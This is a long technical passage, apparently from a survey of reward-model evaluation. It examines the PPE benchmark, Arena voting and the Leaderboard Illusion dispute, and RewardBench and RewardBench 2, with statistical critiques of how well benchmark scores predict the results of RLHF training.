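JudgeBench and RM-Bench mostly test whether a verifier prefers correct answers to wrong ones. Developers also use reward models on the many requests that have no single correct answer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers both kinds of request with a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Half of it takes its labels from human votes, and the other half from checking whether answers are correct.

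RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. The best test of a reward model is how well the language model trained with it performs, but measuring that takes a full training run. Frick and colleagues did nine such runs to find out whether PPE scores, which take much less compute, predict that performance.

### How Arena collects votes

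The votes come from Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023, later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how it works. A visitor types a request, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

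Visitors don't have to check facts before they vote. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform's method, experts used a search engine to rejudge a sample of the visitors' comparisons. Visitors agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, only slightly less often than two experts agreed with each other (79.4% on one pair of models and 89.8% on another). Both pairs consisted of GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, though, and agreement is probably lower when the models are closer in quality.

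Visitors have also become harder to please. Across fourteen pairs of unchanged models, Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, which is reassuring for PPE because it uses only the winners.

### Where the two halves come from

For the preference half, Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 votes on 20 popular models, balanced so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then sampled 16,038 pairs from the rest. About 55% of the requests are in English, and the others cover around 120 languages.

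The paper attributes these votes to 6,120 people, but an appendix gives the same number for the 12,190 votes in the later training experiment, where it fits the stated average of 1.99 votes per person. Two separate collections are unlikely to have the same number of voters, so the count for the 16,038 pairs may be a mistake.

The correctness half uses questions from five existing benchmarks:

| Source | Subject | How a response gets its label |
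|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | The chosen option must match the answer key |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | A symbolic solver compares the final answer with the key |
| GPQA | Advanced science | The chosen option must match the answer key |
| MBPP-Plus | Short Python programs | The program must pass unit tests |
| IFEval | Following instructions | A program checks whether the response obeys them |

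Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each answered up to 500 questions per source, 32 times per question. The researchers dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They sampled 2,555 prompts from the rest, with 81,760 responses in total.

The lower limit is meant to remove questions that a model gets right only by luck. But GPQA questions have four options, so a guess is right about 25% of the time, and many lucky answers probably remain. These may be one reason no verifier scored above 63% on GPQA.

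Frick and colleagues rejected labels from language models because they can carry the labeling model's preferences into the benchmark. Like LLM-AggreFact and Hard2Verify, their benchmark also avoids planted errors, which may not resemble natural ones. During training, a reward model scores ordinary responses from one model, so the researchers wanted test pairs of that kind. The correctness half meets this aim well, but the preference half compares responses from different models. Its votes are also hardly the "unbiased estimate of real-world human preference" that the paper calls them, because people who visit a site for comparing chatbots are not a random sample of users.

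### Accuracy, AUC and best-of-K curves

On the preference half, pairwise accuracy is the share of non-tied votes in which the verifier picks the same winner as the visitor. On the correctness half, it is the share of pairs in which the verifier prefers the correct response to the incorrect one. PPE uses five such pairs per prompt.

The second measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Su and colleagues also used with UniFact. Here it is the probability that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one. The ROC curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted as the passing score is lowered.

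AUC is stricter than pairwise accuracy because it also compares responses to different questions. For example, a verifier might score the right answer 0.5 and the wrong one 0.3 on one question, then 0.9 and 0.7 on another. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the second wrong answer outscores the first right one, so the verifier ranks only three of the four pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, and its AUC is 0.75. PPE reduces this effect by rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before computing AUC.

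The best-of-K curve shows what happens when the verifier chooses among more and more responses. For each K from 1 to 32, it gives the probability that the highest-scoring of K random responses is correct:

curve(K) = E[correctness of the highest-scoring response among K]

A good verifier's curve rises with K because a larger sample is more likely to include a correct response. But it is also more likely to include a wrong response that the verifier overrates.

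Suppose that half of a model's responses are correct, 48% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but very impressive. The verifier scores the impressive ones highest, then the correct ones, then the ordinary wrong ones. Its pick is correct if the sample has no impressive wrong response and at least one correct response, which has probability 0.98^K − 0.48^K:

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
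|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This verifier | 50% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| Perfect verifier | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

This verifier has a pairwise accuracy and an AUC of 96%, because it ranks only 4% of the wrong responses above correct ones. Yet at K = 32 it does barely better than picking a response at random. PPE therefore reports the curve's highest point, its value at K = 32, and its average squared distance from a perfect verifier's result.

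Real reward models show the same pattern, especially on MBPP-Plus. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among Claude 3 Haiku's responses, its best results on the five sources averaged 56.5%, but its results at K = 32 averaged 46.2%.

PPE also measures whether a verifier ranks the 20 models in the same order as the voters do. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any verifier on individual votes, 56.6%, but its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Errors on single votes can cancel out over thousands of comparisons. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a verifier for training and rank correlation to choose one for comparing models.

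### Training nine models

For the validation, Frick and colleagues picked nine popular general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from the same pool of Arena votes as PPE's preference half. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 16 times, and each reward model scored the answers. Its top answer to each prompt became the "chosen" response, and one at a random rank became the "rejected" response.

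The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on each reward model's pairs. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In September 2024 they put the nine models on Arena with three they had not trained and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score after training |
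|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
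| None (untrained Llama) | – | – | 1178 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so only the top four models are clearly better than the untrained one. The best gained 38 points, which on Arena's scale means winning about 55% of the time against the untrained model. Training with the largest reward model, Nemotron, produced no gain.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and these results. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the same results, so reward models that did better on RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots.

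Agreement with votes predicted the new votes better than accuracy on correctness did, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.60 in the table. The 0.77 presumably comes from a narrower category or another way of combining scores. How well a verifier ranked the 20 models had almost no predictive value. A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the new votes slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest this is because a model in training can exploit any weak area, but the difference is far too small to establish with nine models.

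### How much nine models can show

Fisher's transformation shows how uncertain a correlation of 0.77 is. It converts r into a quantity z whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.77 / 0.23) = 1.02

The standard error of z depends only on the number of models:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √6 = 0.41

The 95% interval for z is 1.02 ± 1.96 × 0.41, or 0.22 to 1.82, which converts back to correlations of 0.22 to 0.95. PPE could therefore predict training results very well or poorly.

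Even this interval is probably too optimistic, because Frick and colleagues calculated dozens of correlations from the same nine models, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

Two reward models also account for much of the result. Without Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, the correlation with the training results falls to 0.28 for votes and 0.29 for correctness. Removing the two best models from such a small group would weaken almost any correlation, but here it also removes the advantage of votes over correctness. Four of PPE's authors, including Frick, had helped develop the Athene models. The votes are still real, but the result would be more convincing if it were replicated with other reward models.

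The experiment also used only one base model and one training method, DPO. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so the model has little chance to find new responses that the reward model overrates, whereas methods that generate fresh responses throughout training give it many chances. The best-of-K curve should matter most for those methods, but this experiment could not test that.

Votes predicted the outcome better than correctness did, which is unsurprising because the outcome was also measured by Arena votes, from similar visitors on similar requests. A reward model that had learned those visitors' taste would do well on both the vote test and the outcome, whether or not the taste was good. Correctness might have been the better predictor if the outcome had been accuracy on hard questions.

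The finding about RewardBench needs similar caution, because all nine reward models had high RewardBench scores. A measure often predicts little within a group selected for scoring high on it, just as height barely predicts scoring among professional basketball players. The experiment is therefore evidence against using RewardBench to choose among its top models, but it doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

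Later papers often treat PPE's correlation with training results as settled, but newer evidence is less favorable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cites the "strong correlation" and calls PPE a reliable benchmark. *R-Align* (2026) compares models trained with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Accuracy on PPE's votes had a correlation of only 0.22 with the trained models' performance, against 0.38 for accuracy on RewardBench 2. A stricter score, which also counts whether the reasoning is sound, had a correlation of 0.95 when measured on another preference dataset. The 0.22 is at the lower end of the interval from PPE's own experiment, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

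*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers a reason why such correlations vary. In its experiments, all reasonably good reward models led to similar results with PPO, a method that generates fresh responses during training. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the trained model or had learned from different prompts. A score for the reward model alone can't capture these mismatches. But PPE's nine runs don't fit this pattern neatly. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family as the trained model, brought no gain, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from another family, brought a gain of 26 points.

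### Length and style

A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of the human votes in PPE. That is better than three of the nine reward models in the training experiment, and only about nine points below the best verifier, a panel of prompted language models, which agrees with 68.6%. On the correctness half, the same rule scores 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Disagreement among voters also limits how high any verifier can score on the votes.

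People may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, which often contain more useful information. But if visitors favor length or formatting for its own sake, a verifier gains accuracy by doing the same, and a model trained with that verifier learns to write more than necessary.

Arena's response is style control. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

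P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β·d))

d measures how much longer and more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and β is the style effect that best fits the votes. The scores s estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. The ranking changed when LMArena first controlled for length and Markdown in 2024.

If better models write longer answers because they have more to say, the correction can count part of their real advantage as style. It also adjusts only for measured features, so a confident or flattering tone still counts toward a model's score.

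Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis with style-controlled scores. The gain of the best trained model over the untrained one shrank from 38 points to 32, so length and formatting explain only a small part of it. They report that the correlations for votes fell slightly while those for correctness did not change. The correlations calculated from the published overall scores fall from 0.71 to 0.66 for votes and from 0.60 to 0.58 for correctness. The drop is a little smaller for correctness, as one would expect from labels that ignore style, but nine models are too few to show that the difference is real.

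### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticize how Arena treats the companies that submit models. They analyzed about 2 million comparisons and found that some companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score usually benefited from luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

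"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In its experiments, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test set built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the gap between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their intervals overlap, and that a language model, not a person, gives the verdicts on Arena-Hard. It also says any company may test several versions, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this benefit shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

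Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Luck alone could plausibly explain LMArena's 11 points. In PPE's training experiment, each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 5 points. With that error, the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 11 points (2.25 standard errors) too high.

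Singh and colleagues' larger estimates come from a simulation that assumes the versions really differ, and the size of the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. The main text of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. LMArena calls the assumed variation arbitrary and argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

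That argument works only if the version that wins on Arena is also the best one for ordinary users. Llama 4 is a counterexample, because in April 2025 the version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena turned out to differ from the one Meta had released. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also tightened its policy.

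These objections mostly apply to leaderboard positions, not to PPE. PPE's labels are individual votes, and in the training experiment each reward model had a single entry and opponents were drawn evenly. The bias toward long answers is more serious for PPE because it affects the labels.

### Changes to Arena up to 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. Since September 2025, models tested anonymously before release have carried a "preliminary" mark until they have enough new votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In the same month, Arena began to filter out visitors whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. It now also publishes a list of retired models, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

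The same policy still lets companies test several versions in private, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public cap and to publish every score permanently. The preliminary mark deals with lucky scores, since new votes correct them, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the version that best suits Arena's visitors.

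Arena has also changed how it collects votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena found that voters in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for style.

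Arena no longer relies on votes alone to rank agents. A leaderboard launched in June 2026 uses signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. Another signal is how reliably an agent runs commands. Arena first measured this with fixed rules, but they counted some successful tests as failures and missed some real errors. Since October 2026, a language model has decided which commands failed, so part of the ranking depends on a verifier.

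## Six skills in one score: RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested a reward model on preference pairs left over from training. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the maximum accuracy on such sets at 60 to 70%, because the people who labeled them disagreed. For *RewardBench*, they wanted pairs with a clear reason for the label, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so that a good reward model could be right every time. RewardBench scores nevertheless correlated negatively with PPE's training results. The same group, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released a harder second version in 2025.

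### Four categories of borrowed pairs

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weak model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Mostly polished, but doesn't follow it |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming | The opposite |
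| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct solution or program | Faulty one |

Nearly all of this material came from existing test sets, including MT-Bench and PRM800K. The score is the weighted average of accuracy over the four categories and a fifth group of older preference data, which counts at half weight.

A reward model could judge some pairs correctly from cues such as length. According to the leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face, chosen responses in the easiest Chat subset average 591 tokens and rejected ones 167, both including the prompt. In the mathematics subset, people wrote the chosen solutions and a model wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could do well by recognizing human writing.

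Reward models soon scored high on RewardBench. The best one in the paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, or 90.8 without the older preference data, and an Nvidia model later reached 94.1. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard and warned that many of the top models were trained on contaminated data.

### How LLMBar makes off-topic responses

All but 37 of the Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built to test whether verifiers can ignore polish. The largest of its subsets uses this method:

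1. Take an instruction, and find the most similar one in the same dataset that still calls for a different answer. For "Suggest a name for a bakery", that might be "Write a slogan for a bakery".
2. Have a weak model answer the original instruction. This is the chosen response.
3. Take a stronger model's or a person's answer to the similar instruction. This is the rejected response, which is often better written but answers the wrong request.
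4. Show the pair to four verifiers based on ChatGPT, in both orders. Drop it if most of the eight verdicts are right.
5. Check every remaining pair by hand, and repair or discard the faulty ones.

In other subsets, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction or an unhelpful answer, or the researchers wrote the pair themselves. They also filtered and edited existing preference data to get another 100 pairs in which one response was clearly better.

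Experts agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, compared with 66% and 63% for two earlier sets of preferences. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the edited pairs but only 73.1% of the off-topic and unhelpful ones. Its accuracy on the latter rose to 80.8% when the prompt told it to check first whether the response carries out the instruction. ChatGPT scored below chance on these pairs, but step 4 makes such a score likely by removing the pairs that ChatGPT usually gets right, much as the selection for VerifyBench-Hard did.

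### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, keeps the idea of clear reasons for labels but replaces the items. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, collected with their consent. Most earlier benchmarks borrowed prompts from the tests that developers run on finished models, so a reward model's score could match the finished model's results partly because both involved the same questions. The researchers compared the new prompts with twenty such tests and found no overlap.

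The responses come from 20 models, because reward models favor text from the model they were built on, and using responses from only one family would have given some of them an advantage. On 977 other prompts, reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (Ai2's family of open models) each ranked responses from their own base family higher than the other reward models did.

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the rejected responses | Source of the label |
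|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaks a stated constraint | Program check |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complies where the rubric calls for refusal | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers a different question | How the response was made, with no check of each item |
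| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | Written and checked by hand |

**Factuality** has the weakest labels. GPT-4o labeled responses accurate or inaccurate without a reference answer. The researchers then grouped one response labeled accurate with three labeled inaccurate and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which was the most accurate. They dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. Because Claude only compared the responses, an item passes its check even if the chosen response contains an error, as long as Claude thinks the other three are worse.

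By construction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once picked the chosen response on every item in this domain. When the researchers later tested it as a verifier, it scored only 73.3% on the same items. They asked it for the best response or a rating, not for the most accurate response, so it may have given weight to other qualities. Its verdicts may also vary from one run to the next. Either explanation is a reason not to treat these labels as facts.

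Reward models trained on Ai2's Tulu preference data scored 8 to 13 points higher on Factuality than those trained on pairs from the developer Skywork, on each of five base models. The researchers conclude that the Tulu data is better for factuality. But GPT-4o labeled the Tulu data too, so part of the advantage may be agreement with GPT-4o.

More than half of the items in the domain contain planted errors, written by models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, but using only those would have left too few items.

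**Precise instruction following** adds a constraint to a user's question. In one item, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four responses follows that constraint. A program checks whether each response does. All four come from the same model, so that the correct one is otherwise about as good as the rest. The researchers also checked by hand that following the constraint had not spoiled the answer, and they left out constraints that usually do, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. This is the hardest domain for nearly every verifier, and many of the best score below 50%.

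For **mathematics**, several strong models answered each question five times, and the most common answer became the reference answer. A small Llama model then compared the responses with this reference. Since both steps can fail, the researchers also checked every item themselves. One question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen response correctly calls it acute and scalene, while the rejected ones call it obtuse because they treat 80° as more than 90°.

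The **safety** prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. GPT-4o applied a rubric for each type of request, and people checked all the items. The researchers left out four types on which opinions are still changing, such as requests that treat the model as a person. Checking by hand can confirm that a label fits the rubric, but it can't show that the rubric is right. In one item, a user asks for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home, and the chosen response refuses and mentions the risk of infection. Many people would prefer instructions with a section on hygiene, but a verifier that shares their preference is marked wrong.

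Most recent models already follow CoCoNot's rules, so RewardBench 2 added older and deliberately unrestricted models and used simple jailbreaks to get enough rejected responses. As with the harmful requests in RM-Bench, a reward model might reject these responses for their style rather than their harmful content.

**Focus** adapts LLMBar's method. A language model writes slightly altered versions of a user's prompt, and the answers to those versions become the rejected responses. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected response discusses the effect on international relations, another the environmental damage, and a third American public opinion. The researchers checked that the method works but did not check each item, so some rejected responses may still answer the original question. They also left out LLMBar's filter for difficult pairs,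 and the leading reward model scores 98.4% on Focus.

In the Focus domain, the same base model scored 71.3% after training on the Tulu data and 93.7% after training on the Skywork data. A low Focus score may therefore mainly mean that a reward model has seen few off-topic responses in training.

High agreement with the labels does not always mean that a reward model judges well. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabeled items in preference benchmarks and found that a leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels suspiciously often.

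### Labels without preferences

Malik and colleagues decided against asking people which response they preferred, a method PPE uses for half of its items. Preferences are subjective, and developers who try to raise their scores end up training models toward the preferences in the labels. They also wanted a benchmark that predicts skills such as mathematics and coding, where a popular answer can be wrong.

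Several domains still depend on judgment. Safety labels reflect a policy. Whether a response is factual is an objective question, but the Factuality labels are the opinions of two models. Focus labels depend on how far a response can stray before it stops being an answer, and nobody decided that item by item. Only the labels for precise instruction following, mathematics and Ties can be settled by a check. These three domains contain only 445 of the 1,865 prompts but make up half of the final score, which is an unweighted average of the six domains.

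Even in the program-checked domain, someone has to decide which qualities matter most. A program can check that a response has no emoji after its second sentence, but not whether this matters more than a clearer explanation. Using one model for all four responses reduces the conflict between following the instruction and explaining clearly, but doesn't remove it.

### One response in four

Except in Ties, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones. A reward model scores the four separately and passes if the chosen response gets the highest score. Random guessing would be right only 25% of the time, which leaves more room between a poor reward model and a perfect one.

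The format also lowers the scores of good reward models. Suppose a reward model prefers the chosen response to any single rejected one 90% of the time, and its three comparisons are independent. It then gets all three right with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

A verifier with the same ability scores 90% on pairs and 73% on items where it must pick the best of four responses. The scores still differ after correcting for chance, which turns 90% into 0.80 and 73% into 0.64.

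The three comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same chosen response. If the reward model underrates that response, it may score all three rejected ones higher. With 90% accuracy on each comparison, the one-in-four score can be anywhere from 70%, if no two mistakes fall on the same item, to 90%, if all three comparisons fail on the same items.

This matters for the headline claim that leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The paper gives both scores for 17 reward models that the researchers trained. One of them scored 88.9 on RewardBench. Cubing that score gives a prediction of 70.3 in the new format, and the model scored 72.6. For 14 of the 17, the RewardBench 2 score is higher than the cubed RewardBench score. The change of format could therefore account for the whole fall, but it probably accounts for only part because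 mistakes tend to coincide. The two averages also cover different domains, and Ties follows a separate rule.

Scoring the new items as pairs would show how much harder they are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) already use them this way in *EnGRICH*, turning the 1,763 items outside Ties into 5,289 pairs.

### Scoring questions with several right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without caring much which right answer it gets. The Ties score combines these two requirements, as an example with made-up scores shows:

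| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (highest-scoring right answer) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Indigo (lowest-scoring right answer) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Brown (highest-scoring wrong answer) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Spread among right answers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Both reward models meet the first requirement because they score all seven colors above brown. Only B meets the second, because the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for right ones. A's scores for red and indigo differ more than its scores for indigo and brown. A model trained with A would have a stronger incentive to say "red" every time than to avoid wrong colors.

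An ordinary preference pair can't reveal this fault, since A would pass any pair of a right color and a wrong one. Ties is also much harder to pass by luck, because a reward model that scored answers at random would almost never put all seven colors on top. Its expected score over the six domains is therefore about 21%, not 25%.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it chooses among responses. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, including tests of mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest for every prompt. The average quality of a model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

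Factuality was the most predictive domain, which is surprising given its labels. The Mathematics domain predicted success in both mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

A correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models is much firmer evidence than PPE's 0.77 over nine, but the 0.87 depends on including very bad reward models. The researchers trained a few of them on data with reversed labels. Among the 17 reward models with both results printed in the paper, the correlation is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three trained on reversed labels. Developers choose among decent reward models, so the lower figure is a better guide to how useful the benchmark is in practice.

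The researchers also tried stronger generators, but most of the 16 responses were then correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. The 0.87 therefore measures how well RewardBench 2 predicts a reward model's ability to select from a weak generator's responses, which vary widely in quality. The benchmark may predict less well for a strong generator, unless the questions are hard enough that the generator often fails.

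### Training with PPO

The PPO results mentioned earlier come from training Tulu 3 8B SFT with these 17 reward models. Performance plateaued among decent reward models and dropped sharply for mismatched ones. Before PPO, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the trained model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
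| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark does identify reward models that are bad enough to do harm, but results level off once scores reach about 50. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.5, and the one that scored 49.8 did as well as those that scored close to 70.

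The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17 and were the best at picking from 16 responses, yet the model gained almost nothing from training with them. The highest scorer raised the model's average by only 0.4 points.

"Lineage" is used narrowly here: two models can share a base model and still count as different lineages. These three reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with Tulu 3 8B SFT and differs from it only in later training. A developer could easily assume that the two are compatible.

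It is unclear why the mismatch does so much damage in PPO and none in best-of-16 selection. One plausible reason is that PPO changes the model that generates the responses, while selection does not, and a reward model from another lineage may score the new responses inaccurately.

These results come from one starting model and only five mismatched reward models. The gap between the lineages persisted when the researchers changed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. But for each reward model they reported the best checkpoint from several settings, which tends to hide differences between the nine good reward models. The plateau near 60 may also be the limit for this small model with these prompts. Training it on the Tulu data with DPO, without a separate reward model, gave almost the same result, 60.3.

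Other benchmarks would not have helped a developer choose better, because RewardBench 2 scores for the 17 reward models correlated at 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.95 with the correctness half of PPE. The reversed-label models raise these correlations too. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench agree less for reward models from outside developers, and the researchers suspect that some of those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

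For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They consider the ranking a reasonable guide for best-of-N sampling.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The ranking published with *RewardBench 2* at ICLR in 2026 dates from the second half of 2025. Ai2 added PGRM, the latest entry in the ranking's top five, to the official leaderboard, *reward-bench*, in August 2025.

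| Verifier | Average | Precise instructions | Math | Ties | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
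| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 |

On RewardBench 2, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores almost five points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the lead comes from Factuality, Safety and Focus. On the other three domains, whose labels can be checked objectively, Gemini averages 77.6 and the Skywork model 75.0. Which model is the better verifier therefore depends on whether a developer trusts the labels for Factuality, Safety and Focus.

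The averages are also less precise than they look. Most of the sampling error comes from precise instruction following, mathematics and Ties, which are small domains with a large share of the weight. The 95% interval is about ±2 points for the top average and about ±7 points for the Skywork model's score on precise instruction following.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) report the best later result in *Skill-RM*. They raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.1 to 85.0 by giving it a library of rubrics, checklists and tools, with a procedure for deciding which to consult. When they put general evaluation resources directly into the prompt instead, the score fell to 77.7, so the gain came from selecting the relevant material. Adding criteria written for individual items raised the score to 86.0, but other verifiers don't get such help. The score of 85.0 is 0.9 points above the Skywork model's,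 which is within the noise, and the comparison includes no frontier model from 2026.

A Stanford database with item-by-item results from 188 verifiers lists *RewardBench 2* as not yet saturated. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in precise instruction following and mathematics, since the leading reward model already scores close to the maximum on Safety and Focus.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when they are reported under the benchmark's name. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, uses 500 of the remaining items to develop its method, and shows the verifier all four responses at once. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only mathematics and safety, and splits each item into three pairs. By the earlier calculation, a verifier that scores 73% in the official format could score 90% on such pairs.

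## Experts, readers and individual users as the source of labels

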